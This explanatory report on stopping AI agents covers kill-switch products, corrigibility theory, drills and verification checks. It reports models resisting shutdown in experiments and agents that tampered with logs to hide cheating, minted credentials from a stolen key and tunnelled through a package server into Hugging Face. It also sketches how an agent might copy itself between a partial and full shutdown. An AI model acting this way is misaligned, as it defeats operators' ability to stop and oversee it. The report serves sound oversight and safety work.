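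ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office workflows, uses the term "kill switch" much more narrowly. Its *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a check for badly configured triggers that waste the customer's money. A trigger counts as out of control if, within 24 hours, it fires at least five times on each of at least 25 records. The software checks once a day and sends a warning email after each of the first two days. On the third day, it disables the trigger, but only if the customer has changed the setting from "warn only" to "enforce".

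With these defaults, a trigger starts the agent at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 times before the software disables it. There is no upper limit, because a trigger that fires a thousand times a day on only 24 records would never meet the test. Customers can change the thresholds, and the defaults are reasonable for catching a billing problem, but they would be useless against an agent that is deleting files. A manager who sees "kill switch" on a list of features could easily think the company has bought protection against that.

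There is little public evidence that these products work. MuleSoft gives no test data, and the TechRadar and Cybernews reports on CrowdStrike's launch cite no independent test. CrowdStrike has relevant experience because it advised OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident, but it also has a product to sell. Until independent results are available, customers can follow MuleSoft's advice to test stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use. The test agent should have a sub-agent, a timer and a valid token, because a simple demonstration is likely to leave these out.

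### How many agents have a documented stop control

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and found that 20 had a documented way for users to pause or stop them. The index's website still listed this edition as current in June 2026. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, was therefore exaggerating when he said at a CrowdStrike launch that companies building agents "never had the off button", as reported by The Indian Express.

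Four of the 30 had no documented stop option even though they can work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The researchers also found that some business platforms offer no way to stop a single agent, so the customer can only stop all of them or withdraw the deployment. In the office-robot example, staff would have to shut down the sub-agent that answers customers' mail in order to stop the one that orders supplies, which would give them a good reason to delay.

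Stop controls matter more for agents that start without a person. Staufer and colleagues list six business platforms whose agents can start in response to an event, such as a new email or a database change, and run without human involvement. The list includes IBM watsonx and n8n, and the researchers' case study of HubSpot Breeze describes similar triggers. These are three of the four agents without a documented stop option, and closing the chat window would not prevent their next run.

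These figures describe documentation, and the researchers did not test whether any control works. A product may have a stop button that its public documents don't mention. A documented button might end only the current reply, as with the voice agents described earlier, and leave timers and tokens in place. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments, so some errors may remain. The products may also have changed since the end of 2025. A company choosing an agent should therefore ask the vendor what the stop control does to sub-agents, scheduled jobs and issued tokens, and test that control before giving the agent access to anything important.

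## Whether the agent has reason to accept being stopped

A documented stop control works only if the agent doesn't interfere with it. The office robot's agent can write to its own server and start programs in the cloud, so it could in principle remove a stop command or run a copy elsewhere. Whether it has reason to do so depends on its goal. Having a "reason" here means only that one action serves the goal better than another. It doesn't require feelings or a fear of death.

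An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal can usually serve it better by staying on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a short version of this argument by Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot built to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, because it has to be on to fetch the coffee.

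Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on could serve one goal and damage another, so the argument needs further assumptions about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. Thorstad mainly addresses claims about existential catastrophe, but the objection also applies to an office agent told both to order paper and to stop on request.

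### What "corrigible" means

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists correction from outside. They require at least four things of it:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
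- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it changes itself or creates new parts. It may create other agents only if those agents are also corrigible.

The last requirement matters a lot for the office robot, because its three sub-agents could otherwise keep working after the main agent stops on command.

Soares and colleagues tried to write this behaviour into the score that an agent maximises, using a technique called utility indifference. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 points. If shutting down on command is worth 0, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it is worth 20, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. Making both outcomes worth 10 removes both incentives in this simple case, and a correction term can keep the two values equal as circumstances change.

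The balanced agent does shut down when someone presses the button, but it won't give up anything to keep the button useful. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes any extra time, the agent leaves the command out. In the office, if giving a new sub-agent a stop control took five extra seconds, the agent would skip it.

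The balancing also makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button, which gives it reason to cause its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values the plan at 10.

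Soares and colleagues found no scoring rule that met all their requirements. They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a construction project. Abandoning the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking down what it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent is uncertain about what its user wants. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can do one of three things:

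1. Act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
2. Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
3. Tell the human what it plans to do, and wait. The human either allows the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A human who knows U and makes no mistakes allows the action only when it is good. Waiting therefore gives the larger of U and 0 in every case. If E[ ] is the average over everything the robot considers possible, then:

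value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

value of the best alternative = max(E[U], 0)

Waiting for the human's decision is always at least as good for the robot as deciding on its own, because the human chooses the better result in each case, while the robot would have to make one choice for all cases. If the robot thinks U, the utility of its action, could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

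Waiting for the human's decision helps the robot only if it treats that decision as information. If it regards a shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike, it does no better by waiting than by choosing the better option itself, whether that is acting or switching itself off. This is a problem for a partial shutdown, since software can't easily tell whether a camera broke or someone unplugged it. The agent may not learn that anyone objected to what it was doing unless someone tells it.

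The robot also needs a way to ask for approval. If it could present its plans only through the speaker, it could no longer ask and wait for an answer after the cut. The office agent can still ask by email, though the person reading the email may know less than someone standing next to the robot.

### An operator who makes mistakes

Suppose the office agent is considering an order that is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.9, and −20 with probability 0.1 because someone may already have bought the same goods. If it orders at once, the expected value is:

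0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If it defers to a human who never errs, the good order goes through and the bad one doesn't, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

Deferring wins if 9 − 11e is more than 7, so e has to be below 2/11, or about 18%.

Before the cut, the robot might announce the order aloud, and an employee could ask what it was for. If the employee is wrong 5% of the time, deferring is worth 8.45 and the agent should ask. After the cut, the employee might see only a one-line request in an email. If the employee is then wrong 25% of the time, deferring is worth 6.25, and an agent that maximises value for the company would place the order without asking. These invented error rates illustrate how a cut can remove the agent's reason to defer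 without changing its goal.

The type of mistake the operator makes also matters. Of the 11 points in the formula, 9 come from refusing good orders and only 2 from approving bad ones. An operator who approves everything gives the company 7, the same as an agent that never asks, while one who refuses everything gives it 0. This agent therefore has most reason to bypass an operator who can't see what is happening and refuses requests to be safe.

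Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait for the human's decision grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though that uncertainty may not be enough.

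Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful. For example, an office agent that asked about every packet of paper wouldn't save anyone work.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A partial shutdown leaves an agent in roughly this position, because the agent can no longer hear anyone in the room but can still read the company's mail and files.

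### When the human and the agent see different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the shared goal and the rational human, but let each side see only part of the situation. In one of their examples, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

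| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The person can then also infer from a request that the assistant has the newer code.

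Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less.

In a variant of the file example, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the best plan is for the assistant to always ask. Letting the person see the full number makes a better plan possible, with an average payoff of 4/3 instead of 1. In that plan, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking.

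Communication has similar effects. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can again always defer without loss. But when communication is limited, adding one message to the set the AI can send can make an AI that always deferred almost never defer. Garber and colleagues constructed games where this happens but leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

A partial shutdown takes information from the agent and the people around it, and removes the spoken channel between them. These results don't establish a general rule for whether the agent will then defer more or less. An operator who unplugs the camera to make the agent more dependent on people may get the opposite result. Giving the operator everything the agent knows about a decision is safer, but a short approval request is a form of limited communication that can backfire.

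The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking does not itself lower the payoff. In the file example, the assistant acts alone because this benefits the person, which raises the question of why anyone should object. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff may leave out things people care about. For instance, a company might want the agent to ask before it spends money, even if asking sometimes leads to a worse purchase.

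### Whether anyone can guarantee deference

Later papers differ on how much uncertainty about goals can achieve. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has reason to resist when it treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as mere interference. The argument doesn't apply to an agent whose uncertainty about its goal is well-founded and who correctly treats people as the source of that goal. But the paper also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that, when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

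Other researchers try to make an agent corrigible without relying on this uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks the agent's objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets a set of corrigibility criteria. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for converting an existing goal into a corrigible one. The paper claims that the method satisfies four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a scoring rule, and it offers an extension for the remaining requirement, which covers newly created agents.

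The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent should compare only courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it never gives anything up to run for longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can reduce the agent's performance. It also says the method doesn't ensure corrigibility, because it treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were certain.

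Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and argues that it is large for the technical solutions proposed so far. Whether the loss is justified depends on how common resistance is, which nobody has established.

A proof covers only agents that meet its assumptions. The office agent is a language model that follows written instructions, and nobody has shown that it maximises any of the scores in these papers. Its operator therefore can't rely on these guarantees and should keep the stop control where the agent can't reach it.

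### The interval between the cut and the stop

The order of the cuts can matter if the agent works out what is coming. This is an argument about how an agent could behave, not a prediction of what a typical agent will do.

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being stopped first at 0. The most it would give up to avoid the stop is:

chance of being stopped × value of finishing

If the agent puts the chance of being stopped at 1%, avoiding the stop is worth only 0.1, so almost no countermeasure is justified. If its camera, microphone and speaker then fail within a minute of each other, and it learns from an email that a technician is coming at noon, it might raise its estimate to 60%. Avoiding the stop would then be worth 6.

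A partial shutdown can give the agent warning of a full one while its processing, network connection and credentials still work. If a technician unplugs the sensors at 14:00 and an administrator suspends the server at 14:40, an agent that takes a turn every ten seconds has 240 turns to act. It could start a copy in its cloud account, leave instructions for a sub-agent, or rush through its remaining orders. Some possible actions, such as saving work to another server, are also normal responses to failing hardware, so the logs may not show why the agent took them.

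Current models can make this kind of inference. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 worked out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and then tried to prevent the shutdown. But a dead camera is a much weaker clue than those emails, which made the plan fairly clear.

Most current agents would probably finish their task or fail at it. When a camera returns an error, a typical agent tries again, looks for another way to do the task, or reports that it couldn't. Unless its input mentions a shutdown, the agent has little reason to connect the error with one. Soares and colleagues also note that it is easy to program simple agents to stop, but that this becomes difficult when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code.

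But even an agent that never thinks about shutdown can finish a payment in those 40 minutes. The default order given earlier, which isolates the server before disconnecting the sensors, avoids both problems. If the only aim is privacy and no shutdown will follow, operators can reasonably tell the agent so.

### What the shutdown experiments show

In recent experiments, some leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and the rate varied greatly between models. Researchers disagree on whether this shows self-preservation, determined pursuit of a task, or confusion about which instruction took priority.

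Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the instructions stated that complying with shutdown took priority. This is fairly good evidence against a survival drive in that model and setting.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports the original experiments, also emphasises the task. The remaining dispute is largely about whether clearer instructions are enough to prevent resistance. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted a little after a very strongly worded instruction, but three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply or why they were being shut down. Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence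 against widespread resistance. He also notes that the task involved no significant harm.

In the experiments, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for operators, who would normally put such a rule in the system prompt.

An agent's motive for resisting shutdown affects the choice of remedy, because better wording can fix a misunderstanding but might not change a settled drive to survive. The motive matters less to someone trying to stop the agent quickly. The coffee robot argument does not depend on a survival drive, and an agent that blocks a shutdown only to finish its work still keeps running. Clear wording also helps only while the agent retains it. Summer Yue's inbox agent apparently lost its instruction to wait when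 the software summarised a long session.

### Stopping an agent through text it reads

Sometimes the person who wants to stop an agent controls none of the computers it runs on. For example, if a stranger's agent is misusing a website, the site's owner may be able to change only the site. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can make such an agent stop.

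Researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including collecting personal data, spreading misinformation and scanning websites for weaknesses. Some agents worked only with text, and others could also process images. A third type had instructions to ignore any stop signal on a page, and a fourth used a model without its usual safety training. The researchers put the text meant to stop the agents on the second page each agent visited.

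A run counted as a success if the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text, before doing anything harmful. The main success rate excludes runs in which the agent had already refused on its own. The researchers also tested the same texts on agents doing 250 harmless tasks. This test used only GPT-5.2, which completed 78.7% of the tasks without the stopping text.

| Type of text | Harmful runs stopped, on average | Harmless tasks still completed |
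| --- | --- | --- |
| Text chosen by a learning algorithm | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten instruction to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Automatically optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. The best result was 98%, for an image-processing agent using Grok-4.3. Across all four types of text, the average was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% for Gemma4. When the agents had instructions to ignore stop signals, the most successful text stopped only 16.4% of runs. The method is therefore weakest against someone who expects it and prepares the agent for it, as a determined attacker probably would.

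The handwritten instruction also stopped nearly all harmless agents, which is an equally serious problem. A site that used it on every page would shut out customers' legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such text only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment or bulk-download pages. They describe the texts as starting points for research and don't consider them ready for use.

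The real success rate would also be lower, because KILLBENCH made sure that every agent that hadn't already refused saw the text. If half the agents never loaded the relevant page, a text that stops 47% of those that read it would stop about 24% overall. KILLBENCH ran each combination once, tested only web agents, and measured whether an agent stopped but not whether its harmful task would have succeeded.

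If the operator can reach the agent, cutting its network access or suspending it is far more reliable than putting text on a web page for it to read. Such text might help against a copy running on a server that nobody has found, provided the copy still reads the web.

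## Checking that the agent has stopped and measuring the kill switch

KILLBENCH could detect when an agent had stopped because its researchers could read everything the agent did. Most operators see much less, and a partial shutdown removes some of what they could see. The office robot was already dark and silent while its agent worked, so its appearance can't show that a later, full shutdown has succeeded.

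The agent's own report is hardly more reliable. A model has to run to write "I have stopped", so the message mostly proves that the agent was working when it sent it. An honest agent can also be wrong, for example if a sub-agent started a program that the main agent has no record of. In the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide from an automated grader that they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

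### Five checks, from quickest to slowest

The operator should run these checks from a machine that the agent has never controlled.

1. **Outbound traffic.** The firewall or the hosting provider can list the connections leaving each server. Blocked attempts count as well, because a stopped program doesn't try to connect. This check misses programs on other machines and traffic that passes through a permitted service. OpenAI's agents got online in July by making an internal package server fetch pages for them, so a monitor that only looked for direct connections to the internet would have missed this.
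2. **Refused credentials.** The operator tries each of the agent's passwords, keys and tokens with a harmless request, and every service should refuse. The request has to reach the service, so the operator should first confirm that a valid account works from the same machine. The check misses credentials that nobody knows about. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials.
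3. **Process and job lists.** The hosting and cloud providers' lists should show no agent, sub-agent or scheduled job. Lists produced on the server itself are weaker evidence, because an agent with administrator rights could have changed the software that makes them. Even a provider's list covers only the accounts that the operator thinks to open.
4. **Processor use or power draw.** A model that is producing text keeps a processor busy, which the provider's usage graph will normally show. An agent waiting for its next email uses almost nothing. If the model runs at another company, the harness may barely register even while the agent is busy, and the model provider's usage record is a better place to look.
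5. **Logs at outside services.** The mail provider, the suppliers, the bank and the cloud provider record what the agent actually did, so the operator looks for entries dated after the stop. Some of these records appear hours late, and many services don't log what a user merely reads. An account that the agent opened under another name will not be among them.

An agent that is only suspended will pass both the traffic and processor checks, even though it could resume in a second. The credential check is the most useful in that case because it shows what the agent could do if someone resumed it.

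One clean result is also weak evidence about the next day. OpenAI lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package server on 6 July. About 35 hours later, agents succeeded. If an agent wakes once a day, a ten-minute watch covers only 0.7% of its cycle, so the operator should repeat the checks just after the next job was due. For a monthly job, reading the schedule is more practical than waiting.

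Someone also has to look for anything the inventory missed. According to The Insider, OpenAI continuously checks whether any models are running outside Control Room, its system for refusing model output to stopped jobs. This check addresses the mistake OpenAI made in July, when staff reported that a family of models had been shut down, then found another copy six days later.

### Devices that are only partly off

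A report that a device is off may be correct but refer only to its main processor. In *Evil Never Sleeps*, Classen, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the software that controls the wireless chips in iPhones and found that some of these chips keep running after the owner switches the phone off.

The main reason is Find My, Apple's system for locating lost devices. During shutdown, the phone's operating system resets the Bluetooth chip, loads 96 public keys onto it, and then stops communicating with it. The phone's power controller keeps the chip powered. The chip broadcasts each key for 15 minutes, for a total of 24 hours, and any nearby Apple device that is online can report where it picked up the signal. If the phone shuts down because its battery is low, the broadcasts last a little over five hours. The chip used for contactless payments can also stay on for up to five hours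 after a low-battery shutdown, but it turns off when the owner shuts the phone down.

The researchers also showed that someone could alter the Bluetooth chip's software to run malware while the phone was off. Because the hardware provides this mode, a software update can't remove it. They tested iPhones up to the 13 series, so later models may differ.

These chips are far too small to run a language model, and the phone's operating system is off. For an AI agent, the finding matters mainly because it shows that a device's black screen and unresponsive button don't prove that its transmitter is off. Users could also make the opposite mistake and expect Find My to locate a phone two days after it was switched off, when it no longer could.

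The problem is more relevant on servers, where a small second computer called a baseboard management controller often provides the management path. CISA (2023) describes the controller as separate from the operating system and able to manage the machine remotely even when the system is shut down. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*, this works as long as the server is plugged in.

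The controller can't run the agent either, but it can switch on the computer that does. An agent with the controller's password could arrange its own restart, perhaps through a program on another machine. The National Security Agency warns in an announcement that attackers can use the controller's software to control a server while "bypassing traditional security tools". NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in such software and built nine working exploits.

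If a power meter shows that a server still draws a few watts after shutdown, the server may only be powering its controller, so the reading doesn't prove that the agent is running. Only unplugging the server rules out a remote restart of that machine. A hosting provider's customer can't unplug it, so they have to ask the provider whether anyone can still turn it on, and with which account.

### How long a stop takes

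Stop time runs from the first harmful action to the moment the agent can no longer act. It has three parts:

stop time = detection + decision + execution

Detection ends when a person notices the problem or a monitoring program flags it. Decision ends when someone with the authority gives the order, and execution ends when the order has taken effect everywhere. Verification comes afterwards and adds no damage if the stop worked, but if a check shows that an agent is still running, the stop time is still growing.

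The company in the earlier example has 50 agents that each make 6 calls a minute, or 300 calls a minute in total. If detection takes 10 minutes, the decision 30 and execution 5, the agents make 45 × 300 = 13,500 calls before they stop. If one agent keeps running during the 20 minutes of checks that follow, it makes another 120.

The kill switch accounts for only 5 of those 45 minutes. The table shows what the company would gain by improving different parts. It uses 35 seconds, which OpenAI gives as Control Room's maximum.

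| Change | Stop time | Calls before the stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 minutes | 13,500 |
| Execution takes 35 seconds | about 41 minutes | about 12,200 |
| Decision takes 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 7,500 |
| Software decides at once, and execution takes 35 seconds | about 11 minutes | about 3,200 |

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes the same distinction, noting that the 35 seconds start only when the stop instruction reaches Control Room. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the two and a half hours passed after someone had begun reviewing the alert, so a faster switch alone would have saved very little time.

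### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. Before the rule, runs tended to continue while responders were unsure.

The alert of 27 June shows the difference. Responders had found that agents were using a package server as a message board and as a way into the network, but staff let the run continue. Under the new rule, responders could hardly have called the alert a false positive, so they would have had to pause the run if the company had graded the alert as severe.

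The rule still allows a long delay. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If a response only just met both targets, an hour would pass before anyone gave the order, and the 50 agents in the example would make 18,000 calls in that time. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short period.

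OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress in early September that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Part of this now seems to exist, as The Insider reports that another model monitors the training of each of OpenAI's most advanced models and can itself signal Control Room to stop the job.

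An automatic stop can only work as well as the monitoring that triggers it. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had by then used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour.

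Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that AI-generated analysis of the agents' behaviour often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. Explaining what hundreds of agents did is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so his criticism probably counts more against using AI to verify a shutdown than against using it to raise an alarm.

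*Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's documentation for software developers, also warns that the system reviews actions asynchronously, so an action may already have taken effect when the monitor flags it. It adds that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. False alarms are the main drawback of letting software decide when to stop an agent, and CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many there have been. For an agent that orders paper, an unnecessary stop does so little harm that an office could reasonably automate the decision today.

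### Two switches that fail together

Suppose a company has two ways of stopping an agent, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one emergency in 400.

Real mechanisms usually share something, such as a cable, a password or the one person who knows how to use them. Engineers call a fault that disables both at once a common-cause failure. If p is each mechanism's failure rate and b is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then:

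chance that both fail = (1 − b)²p² + bp

The (1 − b)²p² term is the probability that both fail for separate reasons, and bp is the probability of the shared fault. With p = 5% and b = 10%, the total is 0.20% + 0.50%, or about 0.7%. That is nearly three times the 0.25% risk with no overlap, and the shared fault causes about 70% of the double failures.

Adding a third mechanism that depends on the same thing only lowers the risk from 0.7% to about 0.5%, and adding more cannot bring it below that. Reducing b from 10% to 1% lowers the risk to about 0.3% with only two mechanisms.

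In the office-robot example, a network cut and a remote stop command can fail together. If the technician sends both instructions from the office over the same internet connection, neither will arrive when that connection is down, and the agent will keep working because its rented server is in a data centre with its own connection. Even when the office connection works, a full network cut also blocks the stop command, so the technician can't then use the command as a backup. A management path removes most of this overlap, and so does a mobile phone with its own data connection and the hosting provider's emergency number.

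Both mechanisms may also depend on the same people knowing which agents are running. If the inventory omits a sub-agent, the technician will neither isolate it nor send it a stop command, however reliable the two mechanisms are.

Published figures on AI monitoring suggest that b can be very high. Axios reports a test from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which an automated monitor examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It caught 8 of them every time and never caught 20 of them, so it caught at least 23% of the attacks in an average trial. If the trials had been independent and the attacks equally hard to spot, it should have missed only about 3 of the 40 in all ten trials. The common cause is that some attacks were harder for the monitor to spot than others. Running the same monitor again does little against an attack that it is bad at recognising.

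The formula describes random faults. An agent that looks for weaknesses may find the shared one, and the 0.7% would then no longer apply. OpenAI's technical report advises companies to assume that models may attack the control systems themselves, and to use several independent controls for each security objective. OpenAI's new design puts one layer of network isolation around each sandbox and a separate layer around the whole group of servers.

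### What a drill can prove

A company that stops a test agent 30 times without a failure might conclude that its kill switch works. It probably does work most of the time, but the result is compatible with a surprisingly high failure rate. If the switch failed 9.5% of the time, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be:

0.905³⁰ ≈ 5%

At 95% confidence, then, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. If no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 10%.

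| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 |

The last row is for two independent mechanisms that each fail 5% of the time. Few companies will run 1,197 full drills, so such a claim has to rest on reasons to believe the mechanisms are independent. The team can check this directly by unplugging the shared connection and trying both. If one of the 30 tests fails, the upper limit rises to about 15%. The team should then find and fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier tests were of the system before the fix.

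These numbers also apply to an emergency only if the drills resemble one. Thirty tests on quiet Tuesday mornings, with the same technician and a cooperative agent, are weak evidence of how the kill switch would perform on a Saturday night. The 35-second maximum for Control Room would likewise be more informative if OpenAI said how many stops it was based on. CIOL notes that the company has given no figures for how often it has used the system.

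Even a few drills are still useful because they reveal more than whether the stop worked. A single drill can show that nobody knows the hosting password, or that the stop takes 40 minutes instead of the five everyone had assumed.

### A drill for the office robot

The company should use a test copy of the agent, with its own mailbox and a dummy supplier account, so that a failed drill does no harm. The copy needs three sub-agents, a job scheduled for the next morning, a token issued minutes before the drill, and one unfinished order. A colleague who isn't otherwise taking part in the drill starts a fourth sub-agent and leaves it off the inventory.

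The colleague starts the drill by making the agent send an unexpected email to a test address once a minute, and notes the time. The people on duty know that a drill will happen that week but not when. They have to notice the emails, decide what to do, stop everything and prove that it has stopped.

The company should repeat the drill under different conditions:

| Run | Condition | What it tests |
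| --- | --- | --- |
| A | An ordinary working day | The basic procedure |
| B | A technician cut the sensors and voice and switched off the motors the day before | Whether anyone notices an agent that looks off |
| C | The office internet connection is unplugged | Whether the two stop mechanisms share a weakness |
| D | The person who wrote the instructions is away | Whether anyone else can follow them |

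A run passes only if it meets all of these criteria:

- Someone notices within 10 minutes, someone gives the order within another 5, and every machine is stopped within 5 more. The test address should therefore receive about 20 emails at most.
- After the stop, the traffic records show no outbound connections or attempts except on the management path.
- Every service refuses the agent's credentials, including the new token, while a valid account still works from the same machine.
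- The providers' lists show no agent, sub-agent or scheduled job. They stay empty after someone restarts the server with its network still blocked, and again after the scheduled job was due.
- The mail provider, the dummy supplier and the cloud provider record nothing new from the agent, and the team has cancelled the unfinished order.
- The team has found the fourth sub-agent.
- The team can name an independent record for each of these results. If anyone relied on the robot's appearance or the agent's own reply, the run fails.

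An office is most likely to fail run B, because the robot gives no sign of activity and some staff will believe that the technician already dealt with it. Unless the mail provider sends an alert about unusual activity, the emails could continue until someone happens to open the test mailbox. The difference in detection time between runs A and B measures how much the office relied on the robot's body to know what its agent was doing. If detection takes 4 minutes in run A and 3 hours in run B, the company needs an alert on the agent's accounts before it next unplugs a camera and leaves the server on.

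The company would need seven and a half years to complete 30 full drills at one every three months. It can automate the technical part with a script that starts a test agent each night, stops it and runs the checks, which gives 30 results in a month. The script can't test whether a tired employee notices the problem and feels entitled to stop the agent, so the company still needs the quarterly drills for that.

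## What laws and standards count as a shutdown

Legislators and standards bodies have to write shutdown criteria that fit many different systems, and they often use words such as "stop" and "shut down" without defining them. A partial shutdown doesn't meet the criteria if a text requires the AI system itself to stop. Some texts also allow smaller measures, and it is less clear whether a partial shutdown satisfies those.

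Few of these texts would apply directly to the company with the office robot, because they mostly cover AI in sensitive uses or the developers of the largest models. The texts still affect an ordinary operator by influencing which stop controls a supplier has to build and who else can switch off the model.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main design requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Paragraph 4(e), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

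A partial shutdown doesn't meet this requirement. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that still reads mail and places orders after losing its camera fits that definition, so the system hasn't come to a halt.

A supplier would have a weak argument that unplugging a camera is enough because the paragraph says "intervene" or "interrupt", since that reading would make the stop button optional. The article does allow some flexibility, because oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A program that only drafts text may therefore need a simpler control than an agent that makes payments.

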